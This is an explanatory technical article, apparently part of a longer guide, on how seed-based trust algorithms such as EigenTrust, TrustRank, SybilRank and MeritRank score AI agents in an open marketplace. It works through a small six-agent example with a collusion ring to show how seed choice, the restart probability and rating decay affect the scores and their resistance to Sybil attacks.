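Agent 5's score of 0.174 is its share of a fixed total, not a 17.4% chance that it will do a job properly. The score depends on how many agents there are and how they divide their trust. Six agents have an average score of 0.167, so agent 5 is slightly above average. If all 50,985 agents registered on Base had scores, the average would be about 0.00002, and an agent with 0.001 would have about 50 times the average. A rule such as "hire any agent above 0.1" would therefore be useless in a growing network.

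An agent's score can also fall when it has done nothing wrong. When agent 7 joined the network, agent 3's score dropped from 0.196 to 0.161 and agent 4's from 0.157 to 0.129, though nobody had complained about either of them. The scores fell because agent 1 had begun to trust agent 7 too, which left less of its trust for agents 2 and 3.

Local trust is relative in the same way, since normalising it hides whether a rater's favourites are excellent or mediocre. A customer that needs to know whether an agent is good enough, not just whether it ranks above the other candidates, needs other evidence, such as the agent's record on similar jobs or its performance on a small trial task.

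Even as a ranking, the scores can mislead customers who follow them too closely. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 good peers with no attackers. When every peer downloaded from the highest-scoring source available, one peer kept gaining trust and was on course to handle virtually every request it could answer. A different peer dominated in each run, which suggests that early luck strongly influenced the result. They then had peers choose sources at random, with probability proportional to score, and reserved a 10% chance for sources that scored zero so that newcomers could build a reputation. The busiest peer then handled 8% of requests, and the system suppressed fake files just as well.

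In the six-agent network, a customer choosing among agents 2, 4 and 5 by this method would pick agent 5 about 41% of the time. If it always took the highest score, it would pick agent 5 every time. Random choice limits the damage when the ranking is wrong, but when the ranking is correct, it still sends some customers to agents they should avoid.

### Who computes the scores

In the simplest arrangement, a central server collects all the ratings and runs the calculation. Everybody then has to trust the server's operator, which is awkward for a network meant to avoid a central authority.

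The calculation is easy to divide among agents, because an agent's new score depends only on its own seed status and the trust it receives from the agents that rated it. Kamvar and colleagues first describe a version in which every peer computes its own score. In each round, a peer adds up the trust it has received, applies the restart, and sends the resulting shares to the peers it has rated. Only a seed needs to know that it is a seed. Its score does not necessarily reveal this to others, since seeds in the researchers' simulations scored above average but rarely highest. In this version, however, a malicious peer can report any score it likes for itself.

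Their secure version therefore has other peers, called score managers, compute each peer's score. A hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable but repeatable number, converts each peer's identifier into several positions in a shared address space. The peers responsible for those positions become its managers. In one illustration, peers 2, 3 and 6 manage peer 1's score. Anyone who knows peer 1's identifier can find all three, ask each for the score, and accept the majority's answer. A peer cannot choose its own position in the address space, so it cannot arrange to manage its own score or an accomplice's.

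Colluders can decide the vote on an agent if they make up a majority of its managers. If 10% of a network's peers collude and each agent has three randomly assigned managers, colluders will hold that majority for about 3% of agents. If 40% collude, they will hold it for about 35%. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a group with more than 40% of the peers could influence the scores, but consider such a group unlikely unless one attacker creates thousands of identities, which is the main worry with AI agents.

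The seeds do not help here, because the hash function assigns managers without regard to their trust scores. Sybil identities that score zero can still vote on everyone else's scores. Kamvar and colleagues propose making identities harder to create, a partial remedy that the network would also need if it had no seeds. They also say that the score managers are not essential and that EigenTrust could use a different scheme to protect the computation from manipulation.

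One option is to publish everything needed to calculate the scores. ERC-8004 already stores its feedback on public blockchains, so anyone who also knew the seeds, the value of a and the rule for converting feedback into local trust could recompute every score and expose an operator that reported false ones. But the seeds would no longer be anonymous, so attackers would know which agents to befriend or take over.

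## How trust falls with distance from the seeds

Trust decreases with each rating that separates an agent from a seed. Some of this loss is deliberate, because each extra rating is another chance for an honest agent to endorse a bad one.

Gyöngyi and colleagues use a web of seven pages, four good and three bad, to show how trust can reach a bad page. An expert checks pages 1, 3 and 6 and finds that only 1 and 3 are good. A simple rule then accepts every page within a fixed number of links of a good seed. Page 2 is one link away, page 4 is two and page 5 is three. Page 5 is bad, but page 4 links to it, so a limit of three links would accept it.

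| Links allowed | Pages accepted | Precision (share of accepted pages that are good) | Recall (share of good pages accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4/5 | 1 |

The other two pages are also bad, so following links further could not improve the result. Two links is the best limit here, but only someone who already knew which pages were bad could have chosen it.

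A fixed limit also fails badly once an attacker gets inside it. Ruderman (2004) points out in *A comparison of two trust metrics* that a bad node accepted with one step to spare can endorse any number of other nodes, and the rule will accept them all.

### Dampening and splitting

Gyöngyi and colleagues reduce trust gradually in two ways. Dampening multiplies it by a fixed factor β below 1 at every link, so a page one link from a seed gets β and a page two links away gets β². Splitting divides a page's trust among the pages it links to. If one seed links to two pages and another links to three, a page that both link to gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6.

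EigenTrust dampens trust by a factor of 1 − a and splits it according to local trust. In the six-agent network, splitting gives agent 5 half of agent 4's trust, and dampening with a = 0.2 reduces that share to 40%.

Neither method is enough alone. If trust is split but not dampened (a = 0), the attacker's ring ends up with all of it. Dampening alone would let agents create trust. With β = 0.8, agent 5, which is three ratings from the seed, could rate 1,000 Sybil identities, and each would score 0.8⁴ = 0.41. Splitting prevents this by dividing agent 5's trust among those identities.

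Gyöngyi and colleagues give a different reason for splitting trust, which is that people who put only a few links on a page tend to choose them more carefully. This is doubtful for AI agents. A purchasing agent with 200 suppliers may know the market much better than one with a single supplier. Yet when a = 0.2, an agent that rates 200 suppliers equally passes only 0.4% of its score to each, while an agent with one supplier passes on 80%.

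### A limit on distant agents

Dampening also guarantees that agents at least k ratings from every seed share at most (1 − a)ᵏ of all trust. The proof uses the earlier formula that writes the scores as a sum over paths, t = a Σ (1 − a)ᵐ(Cᵀ)ᵐp:

1. If m is less than k, the trust in (Cᵀ)ᵐp has followed too few ratings to reach the distant agents.
2. If m is k or more, the entries of (Cᵀ)ᵐp still add up to 1, so the distant agents together hold at most 1. The term therefore adds at most a(1 − a)ᵐ to their combined score.
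3. Adding these amounts for m = k, k + 1, k + 2 and so on gives (1 − a)ᵏ.

The visitor can stop at an agent k ratings from the nearest seed only if it first follows k ratings without stopping, which has probability (1 − a)ᵏ.

Agents 5 and 6 are at least three ratings from the seed, so with a = 0.2 they can together hold at most 0.8³ = 0.512 of all trust. They hold 0.314. The limit would be the same if the attacker had two million identities at that distance, but those identities would share it with any honest agents there.

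The guarantee covers the group as a whole, so a distant agent can still outrank a nearer one, as agent 5 does.

### Choosing the restart probability

Changing a can reverse the ranking. These are the final scores in the six-agent network for four values:

| Agent | a = 0.15 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (seed) | 0.183 | 0.238 | 0.342 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 0.078 | 0.095 | 0.120 | 0.133 |
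| 3 | 0.174 | 0.196 | 0.214 | 0.190 |
| 4 | 0.148 | 0.157 | 0.150 | 0.095 |
| 5 (attacker) | 0.226 | 0.174 | 0.103 | 0.032 |
| 6 (attacker) | 0.192 | 0.139 | 0.072 | 0.016 |
| Ring's total | 0.418 | 0.314 | 0.175 | 0.048 |

TrustRank's decay factor of 0.85, long the standard choice for PageRank, corresponds to a = 0.15. At that value, agent 5 has the highest score in the network, above even the seed. When a exceeds about 0.28, every honest agent outranks both attackers. A customer who chooses among agents 2, 4 and 5 in proportion to their scores picks agent 5 about 41% of the time at a = 0.2 and about 12% of the time at a = 0.5.

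The ring's score falls most because it depends on long walks. *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (Levien, 2004) gives the average number of links a visitor follows as (1 − a)/a, which is 5.67 when a = 0.15, 4 when a = 0.2 and 1 when a = 0.5.

The same number appears in a limit that Ruderman proves. If no seed is bad, the bad nodes' total score is at most (1 − a)/a times the score that the nodes they fooled had before the attack. Suppose agent 4 gave all its trust to agent 3 before it met agent 5. With a = 0.2, agent 4 would have scored 0.296, so the limit on the ring is 4 × 0.296 = 1.19. This is more than all the trust in the network, so it doesn't constrain the ring. With a = 0.5, the limit is 0.111, and the ring gets 0.048.

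An operator could use similar arithmetic to choose a. Suppose every honest agent gives 5% of its trust to attackers, who never give any back. The attackers' total trust is then 0.05 × (1 − a)/a times the honest agents' total. They end up with 22% of all trust when a = 0.15, 17% when a = 0.2 and 5% when a = 0.5. The operator would have to estimate the 5%, perhaps by auditing a sample of ratings. Levien thinks 0.15 is probably a good balance for the web, but gives no measurements to support it.

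A drawback of a high a is that customers who follow the scores will send much more of the work to the seed. The seed's score rises from 0.238 to 0.533 as a goes from 0.2 to 0.5. If a were 1, the scores would equal the seed vector, and the ratings would have no effect.

### Honest agents far from any seed

Agent 4's score falls from 0.157 to 0.095 when a rises to 0.5 because it is two ratings from the seed. It did make a mistake by rating agent 5 well, but an agent with a spotless record in the same position would lose just as much.

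Agents 5 and 6 could also have been honest newcomers who did a small job for agent 4, then hired each other and were satisfied. Their ratings would be identical to the ring's, and raising *a* would still cut their combined score from 0.314 to 0.048. The formula gives lower scores to distant agents because they are harder to vouch for, whether or not they have done anything wrong.

Distance from the seeds can lower trust scores across most of a network. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) simulated a social network with 10,000 real users, 5,000 fakes, five seeds and 10,000 friendships between real and fake users. It ran EigenTrust and divided each user's score by their number of friends. Users near the seeds scored very highly, but more than 9,400 of the real users had low scores and were indistinguishable from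 fakes. The number of friendships between real and fake users is extreme, but the simulation shows how little a low score may reveal about an agent far from the seeds.

Agents without any ratings are even worse off. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites in the TrustRank experiments had no incoming links, so all of them would score zero unless someone made them seeds. This matters little for a search engine, since such sites rank low anyway, but a new agent may never get the job that would earn its first rating.

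Whom a newcomer contacts and how they respond can also help identify fakes. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a system that uses this evidence from friend requests on Facebook. For accounts that had sent only a few requests, it ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random real user over 90% of the time. An agent network could similarly track which clients a newcomer approaches and which of them turn it down. However, SybilEdge was trained on accounts already labelled, and a young agent network may have few confirmed attackers to use as training examples.

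### Capacities that shrink with distance

Advogato, a website for free software developers that opened in 1999, accepted or rejected each member instead of computing a score. Members certified one another, and only accepted members could post articles. Levien built the site around a method based on network flow that he had developed with Alexander Aiken. *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (Levien and Aiken, 1998) originally proposed the method for checking who owns a cryptographic key.

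The method has three steps:

1. Give each member a capacity that depends on its distance from the seed. According to Ruderman, the site used 800 for the seed, 200 for members one or two steps away, 50 at three steps, and less beyond that.
2. Send as much flow as possible from the seed along the certifications. A member with capacity c keeps one unit for itself and can pass on at most c − 1.
3. Accept every member that keeps a unit.

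Suppose the six-agent network used capacities of 6 for the seed, 3 for agents one step away, 2 at two steps and 1 for any further away. Agent 3 can receive three units, keep one and pass two to agent 4. Agent 4 keeps one and passes the other to agent 5, which keeps it and has none to pass to agent 6. The method accepts agents 1 to 5, so the attacker gets one place. It would still get only one if agent 5 certified a thousand Sybil identities.

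Flow can reach bad members only through honest members who have certified them, so the number of bad members accepted is at most the sum of c − 1 over those honest members. On the real site, fooling one member three steps from the seed could admit up to 49 attackers, and fooling one next to the seed could admit up to 199.

These capacities make sense only if members near the seed are harder to fool. Ruderman sees little reason to believe that a member four steps away is four times harder to trick than one five steps away. *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* contrasts this assumption with PageRank's assumption that popular pages are harder to compromise. PageRank's assumption is more plausible for websites, whose owners protect them as they grow, than for AI agents. An agent that hires hundreds of others may be popular and still be easy to win over with a job done well at a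 low price.

Ruderman also found that an attacker can raise a fooled member's capacity. Suppose capacities at successive distances are 400, 100, 25, 8, 2 and 1. The attacker fools one member with a capacity of 400, and 400 distant members with a capacity of 1, who can pass nothing on. At most 399 bad members can get in. The member with a capacity of 400 then certifies one of the attacker's identities, which certifies the 400 distant members. They are now two steps from that member, so each has a capacity of 25. The limit rises to 399 + 400 × 24 = 9,999.

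This weakens the guarantee, but the seed's capacity still limits how many of the 9,999 attackers can get in. All the flow starts at the seed, so a site whose seed has a capacity of 800 can never accept more than 800 members in total.

The evidence from the live site is mixed. Levien reports very little spam or trolling after about 18 months, with more than 1,000 active members, and calls this strong anecdotal evidence. But there was no comparison site, and a message board for programmers may not have been worth much effort to attack. Ruderman describes a fake account in the name of Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. By December 2004, 288 members had certified it at the highest level and the algorithm had accepted it. One of them wrote that he was fairly sure it was fake but wanted to honour the real Stallman.

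### Stopping the walk early

Cao and colleagues limit reach by stopping the calculation before trust spreads throughout the network. Their system, SybilRank, uses mutual friendships and starts by dividing a fixed amount of trust among the seeds. In each round, every user splits all of its trust equally among its friends, with none set aside to return to the seeds. SybilRank stops after a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. It then divides each user's trust by their number of friends and ranks users by the result, with likely fakes at the bottom.

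If the rounds went on indefinitely, trust would spread until everyone had the same amount per friend. But fakes usually have few friendships with real users, so trust takes a long time to reach them. In an example with five real users and four fakes, every real user had more trust per friend than any fake after four rounds. After more than 50 rounds, the difference had disappeared.

Stopping early would not help EigenTrust in the same way, because the restart makes its scores settle so quickly that they are nearly final by the time SybilRank would stop. The restart also keeps sending trust back to the area around the seeds, which favours any fakes there. SybilRank gives real users roughly equal trust wherever they are, provided they are well connected. If attack edges are also placed at random, the number of fakes that outrank real users grows at most in proportion to the number of attack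 edges multiplied by the logarithm of the network's size.

Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. Staff inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts and found that all were fake. They then checked 100 random accounts from each group of 50,000, working up from the bottom. About 90% of the lowest 200,000 accounts were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users reported. Above the lowest 200,000, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then to 10%, because fakes with many real friends ranked higher.

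This is much stronger evidence than Advogato's, but it leaves out very recent users and the number of fakes the system missed, which both matter for agents. The researchers set very recent users aside because real newcomers have few friends and would look fake, and they could not publish the number of missed fakes. Boshmaf (2016) later tested Íntegro, which adds a classifier to predict which real users will be victims of fakes, and reports up to ten times SybilRank's precision on the same network. Ranking users by connections alone evidently left a lot of room for improvement.

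Agent ratings are also a poor substitute for friendships in SybilRank. If it treated every rating as a two-way link, an attacker could connect itself to a seed just by giving it a good rating. Job records signed by both parties would prevent that, but it may be easier to get an honest agent to sign for one small job than to get a person to accept a stranger as a friend.

### Penalising a single route

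An attacker who has fooled only one honest agent receives all its trust through that agent. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) penalises this through "connectivity decay". It runs many walks from the seed. Among the walks that reach a given agent, if the share passing through any one intermediary is above a threshold, it multiplies the agent's score by 1 − β, where β is now the size of the penalty. MeritRank also normalises ratings, as EigenTrust does, and stops each walk with a fixed probability at every step ("transitivity decay").

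In the six-agent network, every path to the ring goes through agent 4. But every path to agent 4 goes through agent 3, so the penalty applies to agent 4 too. With a = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the scores of agents 4, 5 and 6 fall to 0.078, 0.087 and 0.070. Agent 2 now outranks the whole ring, but agent 5 still outranks agent 4. The rule cannot distinguish an attacker with one victim from an honest agent with one client, and newcomers often have only one client.

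Nasrulin and colleagues simulated attacks on 153 weeks of data from the forum of MakerDAO, an online organisation whose participants vote on proposals. The network had 2,057 participants. Each week they connected a seed to the ten most reputable participants, and they chose the attacker from those ten. This is a severe test because distance does little to lower the score of an attacker so close to the seed. Transitivity decay still limited how much the attacker could gain by adding Sybil identities. Connectivity decay reduced the gain further and changed the other scores less. Nasrulin and colleagues write that β = 0 removes the gain entirely, which is presumably a slip, because β = 0 means no penalty in their formula.

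Another way to demote rings is to ignore an agent's closest supporters. In *Web Spam Detection*, Becchetti, Castillo and colleagues noticed that spam pages often get most of their support from pages just a few links away, which the spammer built for the purpose. Their Truncated PageRank ignores paths up to a chosen length. Together with PageRank and other link measures, it helped a classifier find about 77% of spam hosts while wrongly flagging around 2% of normal ones. A seed-based system could not simply adopt this rule, because it would discard the shortest paths from the seeds, which are the ones there is most reason to trust.

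### Ratings that lose weight with age

Some agent protocols also reduce trust over time, because an agent may have changed since it was rated. Its operator may have replaced the underlying model, for example. This is a separate problem from distance, which weakens trust because any agent along the path may have judged badly. *Agent Reputation Infrastructure*, an open protocol that combines seeds with a version of PageRank, halves a rating's weight every 30 days, compared with 90 in Hori's draft. The protocol's developers say this stops agents from relying on old work for their reputation, but give no test results.

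Nasrulin and colleagues found that time decay made Sybil attacks more profitable. They tried reducing the scores each week and, separately, reducing the ratings, and in both cases the attacker gained least with no decay. *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (2022) attributes this to a naive implementation that favours new ratings over old ones. An attacker can always produce new ratings between its own identities, whereas honest agents have to wait for real jobs.

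Normalising the ratings makes this worse. Suppose a client has recorded eight more good jobs than bad from a bookkeeper, all 180 days ago, and today a new agent does one good job for the same client. Without time decay, the new agent gets 1/9 of the client's trust, or 11%. If ratings halve every 90 days, the bookkeeper's score shrinks from 8 to 2 and the new agent gets 33%. If they halve every 30 days, the bookkeeper's score shrinks to 0.125 and the new agent gets 89%. One small job then outweighs a long record of good work, which makes it much easier for an attacker to win an honest agent's trust.

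Without the new agent, time decay would have had no effect. The bookkeeper would still get all of the client's trust, because dividing by the total cancels any reduction that applies equally to every rating. An agent can therefore keep the trust it earned from old work, as long as its clients have not rated anyone else since.

A better rule would return the lost weight to the seeds. With a 30-day half-life, the client would still divide by the original total of 9, so the bookkeeper would get 1.4%, the new agent 11%, and the seed vector the remaining 87.5%. The new agent would gain nothing as the bookkeeper's rating aged. But attackers could still refresh their own ratings every day, while an honest agent that seldom hires anyone would gradually lose its influence.

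## How scores change when the seeds change

Agent 1 has been the only seed in the six-agent network so far. People could just as well have checked agent 4, which is also honest, and the scores would have come out very differently. These are the final scores at a = 0.2 with each agent in turn as the sole seed:

| Score of | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Seed 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
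| Agent 1 | 0.238 | 0.095 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.095 | 0.238 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0.196 | 0.196 | 0.294 | 0.118 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.235 | 0.294 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 5 (attacker) | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.261 | 0.327 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Agent 6 (attacker) | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.209 | 0.261 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| Ring's total | 0.314 | 0.314 | 0.471 | 0.588 | 1 | 1 |

With agent 4 as the seed, the ring holds 0.588 of all trust instead of 0.314, because the seed is now next to the attack edge. Agents 1 and 2 score zero, since no path of ratings leads from agent 4 to either of them. Agent 4 is as honest as agent 1 and is a worse seed only because of whom it has rated.

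### Scores as a weighted average

The table also gives the scores for any longer list of seeds. As long as every agent rates someone, the scores are a weighted average of the columns, and the weights are the entries of the seed vector:

t = p(1)·t₁ + p(2)·t₂ + … + p(6)·t₆

Here tᵢ is the column for seed i. If agents 1 and 4 are seeds with equal weight, the ring holds (0.314 + 0.588) ÷ 2 = 0.451.

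This follows from the earlier formula for scores as a sum over paths. Each term multiplies p by a matrix that depends only on the ratings, so splitting p into parts, calculating the scores for each part and adding them gives the same answer. *Scaling Personalized Web Search* (Jeh and Widom, 2003) calls this the Linearity Theorem and describes each column as one page's "view of the web".

An average can't be better than its best member. Adding agent 4 to a seed list that contained only agent 1 strengthens the ring, even though both seeds are honest. A longer list still dilutes the effect of any single bad choice.

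### A limit on the total change

Suppose an operator replaces the seed vector p with a new one, q. The total change in the scores, adding up every rise and fall, is at most the total change in the seed vector:

1. Take the old final scores and run one more round with q. Only the seed term differs, so this round changes the scores by a(q − p).
2. By Gleich's bound, the old scores are at most 1/a times that change away from their new final values.
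3. The a and the 1/a cancel, leaving the total size of q − p.

Making agent 4 a seed alongside agent 1 moves ½ of the advance trust from agent 1 to agent 4, a total change of 1 counting both the loss and the gain. The scores change by 0.41 in total. They would change by 1 only if agents 1 and 4 could reach no agents in common.

Since the scores always sum to 1, total gains equal total losses, and no agent can gain or lose more than half the total change. On a list of 100 equal seeds, replacing one changes the seed vector by 0.02, so no score can move by more than 0.01. That limit is small in absolute terms, but it is about 500 times the average score in a network the size of Base.

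Small changes in scores can change the ranking when the scores are close together. If the operator moves 10% of the advance trust from agent 1 to agent 4, no score changes by more than 0.024, but agent 5 overtakes agent 3 for second place, with 0.190 against 0.188. If the operator moves 17% instead, agent 5 takes first place.

### What no choice of seeds can fix

In every row of the table, the agent's score is highest when it is the only seed. *On the Localization of the Personalized PageRank of Complex Networks* (2012) proves that this always happens, and that a suitable seed vector can produce any score between the lowest and highest entries in a row. Agent 5's score can therefore be anywhere from 0.174 to 0.556. Agent 1 was already as good a seed as any for keeping that score low, and no list of seeds could keep the ring below 0.314. Going lower would require the operator to raise *a*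 or agent 4 to withdraw its rating of agent 5.

Some rankings also cannot be produced by changing the seeds. *Fully personalized PageRank and algebraic methods to distribute a random walker* (Contreras-Aso, Criado and Romance, 2025) discusses a test, first set out in *Can the PageRank centrality be manipulated to obtain any desired ranking?* (2022), for whether the seed vector can produce every possible order of the agents. The test is to add up the shares of local trust that each agent receives. If the largest total is below 1/(1 − a), every order is possible.

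In the six-agent network, agents 3 and 5 have the largest total, 1.5. At a = 0.5 the limit is 2, so all 720 orders are possible. All six agents tie when agents 1 and 2 each get ¼ of the advance trust, agents 3 and 5 each get 1/12, and agents 4 and 6 each get 1/6. Small adjustments to these shares can then put the agents in any order. At a = 0.2 the limit is 1.25, and a six-way tie would require negative advance trust for agents 3 and 5. As a result, agent 5's score is at least 1.11 times agent 4's, whichever seeds people choose.

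Contreras-Aso and colleagues report that none of the 84 real networks they studied allowed full control at the standard a = 0.15. Larger networks tended to allow less control. The limit is strict for popular agents. If ten clients have all rated the same supplier and no one else, the supplier's incoming trust weights add up to 10, and full control would require a above 0.9.

This gives an operator another reason to hesitate before raising a. A high value weakens collusion rings, but it also gives more power to whoever sets the seed vector. At a = 0.5, an operator could rank the six agents in any order without changing any ratings. Some of those orders would require giving advance trust to agents that nobody had checked, which customers could notice if the seed vector were public.

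### Agents that rate nobody

The weighted average is exact only if every agent rates someone. Otherwise, EigenTrust's default puts the seed vector in the empty rows, so changing the seeds also changes the matrix. Gleich shows that this default affects only the scale of the scores. One can therefore let the trust that reaches agents who rate no one disappear at the next step, then divide the remaining scores by their total to get the same scores. *The Power of Local Information in PageRank* (2016) notes that, for ordinary PageRank, this kind of rescaling preserves the ratios between scores and therefore the ranking.

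Those ratios apply to one fixed list of seeds. When seeds are combined, the division changes how much each seed counts. In the seven-agent network, where agent 7 rates nobody, the ring holds 0.258 with agent 1 as the seed and 0.588 with agent 4. With both as equal seeds, it holds 0.446, which is above the midpoint of 0.423. All of agent 7's trust comes from agent 1, but agent 7 returns half of it to agent 4, so agent 4's column counts for 57% of the result.

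The limit on the total change also rises. If agents without ratings hold a share D of all trust before the change, Gleich's inequality gives a limit 1 + D(1 − a)/a times as large. This factor is only 1.31 in the seven-agent network, but it would be 3 if such agents held half of all trust.

### Agents and communities the seeds miss

Agents 1 and 2 score zero when agent 4 is the seed, however much good work they do for each other. To score above zero, they need a rating from an agent that the seed can reach, or a seed of their own.

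Even a very long list of seeds can fail to reach most of a network. In *Topical TrustRank*, Wu, Goel and Davison (2006) calculated trust scores for 65 million web pages. They used 194,000 seed pages from the Open Directory Project, a web directory compiled by human editors, but about 80% of the 65 million pages still scored zero.

Agents that the seeds reach may also score low because their community has few seeds. Suppose a network is half bookkeepers and half translators, and every agent gives 98% of its trust to its own profession. With a = 0.2 and a bookkeeper as the only seed, the bookkeepers hold 93% of all trust. With ten equally weighted seeds, nine of them bookkeepers, the bookkeepers hold 84%, and the average bookkeeper scores more than five times as high as the average translator, even though the translators may be just as reliable.

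Gleich describes the same effect in general terms. If the seeds lie in a fairly isolated region, scores are high inside it and low elsewhere. He presents this as an advantage for researchers exploring the surroundings of a few known points, such as proteins linked to a disease, but it is a disadvantage in a score meant to compare agents across a whole market.

### Topical TrustRank

Wu and colleagues worried that this bias would help spammers. Popular topics have more seeds and probably attract more spam, so a spam page that fools somebody in a popular community may outrank good pages elsewhere. In their eight-page example, one topic has a single seed and the other has two. A page one link from the single seed scores 0.060, while a page two links from the other topic's seeds scores 0.085. If the more distant page is spam, TrustRank has ranked it above a page that is more likely to be good.

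To fix this, they run TrustRank separately with each topic's seeds and add up the results. The nearer page then scores 0.173 and the more distant one 0.152.

Because scores are a weighted average over seeds, this sum gives much the same ranking as a single run with different advance trust. The lone seed gets half and the other two get a quarter each, instead of all three getting a third. In effect, Topical TrustRank sets the seed vector so that every topic has equal weight. The two calculations may differ slightly if some pages have no links.

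Wu and colleagues tested the method on about 350,000 Swiss websites, with 20,005 seeds in 20 topics. A search company gave them a list of 3,589 known spam sites. The researchers ranked all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 buckets with equal total PageRank, so the top buckets held the fewest sites. For each of the other rankings, they filled buckets of the same sizes and counted the known spam sites in the top ten buckets.

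| Method | Spam sites in the top ten buckets |
|---|---|
| PageRank | 90 |
| TrustRank | 58 |
| Seeds split into random groups (ten trials) | 46 to 74, average 55 |
| Topical TrustRank | 42 |
| Topical TrustRank with four refinements | 33 |

The refinements were using narrower topics, dropping the lower-scoring half of each topic's seeds, and weighting both the seeds and the topics by PageRank. Weighting seeds by PageRank did not reliably help by itself, since it reduced Topical TrustRank's count to 37 but raised ordinary TrustRank's from 58 to 63.

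The random groups had the same sizes as the topics. These trials used the same seeds and links and varied only the seeds' weights, yet the number of spam sites near the top ranged from 46 to 74. That is good evidence that the seed vector matters in practice. All ten trials also did worse than grouping by topic, so the improvement probably didn't come from reweighting alone.

However, TrustRank and the basic topical version differ by only 16 sites. Across all the known spam sites, Topical TrustRank moved the average site down 1.29 buckets from its PageRank position, compared with 1.26 for TrustRank. The seeds included 95 of the known spam sites, so vetting the seeds better might have changed all these results.

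In a second test, Wu and colleagues sampled pages from the 65 million that each method had ranked lower than PageRank did. About 30% of the sampled pages that Topical TrustRank demoted were spam, compared with 20% for TrustRank. The samples had only 164 and 148 pages, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that giving small communities more weight also helps the spam inside them. An attacker who understood the rule would look for the topic with the fewest seeds. If a topic with five seeds gets as much advance trust as one with 500, each of the five carries 100 times as much trust as each of the 500 and is a far better target.

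Choosing seeds by topic also doesn't change the ratings. *TrustFlow* points out that a method that varies only the seeds can't tell an endorsement for medical work from one for coding. If a medical seed hires a programmer and rates it highly, the programmer's medical score goes up.

### One list for everyone or a list for each customer

Jeh and Widom wanted web users to have their own rankings, with their bookmarks as the seeds. A purchasing agent could likewise use suppliers whose work it has checked as its seeds. It would not have to rely on an operator's choice of seeds, and an attacker who had gained the trust of the operator's seeds would not automatically have gained the trust of the purchasing agent's. If the purchasing agent mostly buys translations, its scores would favour agents that good translators recommend.

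A shared seed list is attractive mainly because everyone sees the same scores. A customer whose seed is agent 1 gives agent 4 a score of 0.157, while a customer whose seed is agent 4 gives it 0.294. Both scores are valid, but the two customers can't usefully compare them, and agent 4 can't advertise either as its reputation. A marketplace that wants to admit only the top 1,000 agents needs one ranking. A shared list also serves new customers, who have no trusted suppliers to start from, and people can check one list much more thoroughly than thousands.

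Personal lists are least helpful to customers who have already been fooled. If agent 4 uses itself as the seed, its mistaken rating of agent 5 is one step away, and the ring holds 0.588. Agent 4 would be better off with a shared list containing only agent 1. But a customer whose own seeds are far from the ring is not harmed when agent 4 makes a mistake, while a shared list that included agent 4 would spread the harm to everyone.

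The amount of computation was a serious objection to personal seed lists on the web. Jeh and Widom note that n pages have 2ⁿ possible sets of seeds, far too many to calculate in advance. The weighted average reduces the problem to one column of scores per candidate seed, and their paper is largely about storing those columns efficiently. For agents, the full table would still be small, with about 5.1 million entries for 100 candidate seeds and all 50,985 agents on Base.

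As a compromise, an operator could therefore check the candidate seeds, publish a column of scores for each, and let customers choose the weights. Taher Haveliwala's *Topic-Sensitive PageRank* (2002) similarly uses 16 shared sets of scores, one for each broad topic, which the search engine mixes to suit each query. Customers could reproduce one another's scores by exchanging weights, but could not add a seed of their own unless someone calculated its column.

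Averaging everyone's personal scores into a shared one would be a mistake in an open agent network, because the average would include the scores of every Sybil identity. Jeh and Widom observe that ordinary PageRank is such an average, taken over all pages with equal weight.

### Leaving out one seed at a time

An operator can find out how much the scores depend on each seed by removing the seeds one by one. Each time, it divides the missing seed's advance trust among the others in proportion to their existing shares and compares the new scores with the old. If every agent rates someone, the table of columns is enough:

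t without seed i = (t − p(i)·tᵢ) ÷ (1 − p(i))

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 4 are equal seeds in the six-agent network.

| Agent | All three seeds | Without 1 | Without 2 | Without 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.119 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.119 | 0.048 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.170 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 0.203 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.157 |
| 5 (attacker) | 0.225 | 0.251 | 0.251 | 0.174 |
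| 6 (attacker) | 0.180 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.139 |

Removing agent 4 lowers both attackers' scores by 23%, while removing either of the other seeds raises them. A sharp fall shows that an agent relies heavily on one seed, and a fall to zero shows that no other seed can reach it. Either result is a good reason to look at the ratings between that seed and the agent, but it doesn't prove an attack, because an honest specialist whose only client is a seed would show the same pattern. Agent 4's own score also falls by 23%, because it is no longer a seed.

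A customer choosing between two agents can check whether their order stays the same whichever seed the operator removes. Agent 5 outranks agent 3 with all three seeds but falls below it when agent 4 is no longer a seed, so that customer should find out more before hiring agent 5. Agent 5 outranks agent 4 in every column, so this order would look reliable, even though agent 5 is an attacker and agent 4 is honest. The error comes from agent 4's rating of agent 5, which stays in the graph no matter which seed is removed.

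## How people choose and check the seeds

An honest agent can still be a poor seed, as agent 4 was, so an operator needs to check whom a candidate has rated as well as whether it does good work. These checks take people's time. Someone who can check only 200 of the 50,985 agents on Base has to choose which ones, and checking an agent that fails adds nothing to the seed list.

### Ranking the candidates

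In TrustRank, Gyöngyi and colleagues use the graph to rank all pages by how useful they would be as seeds. An expert then judges as many pages as the budget allows, starting from the top. The pages that pass share the advance trust equally.

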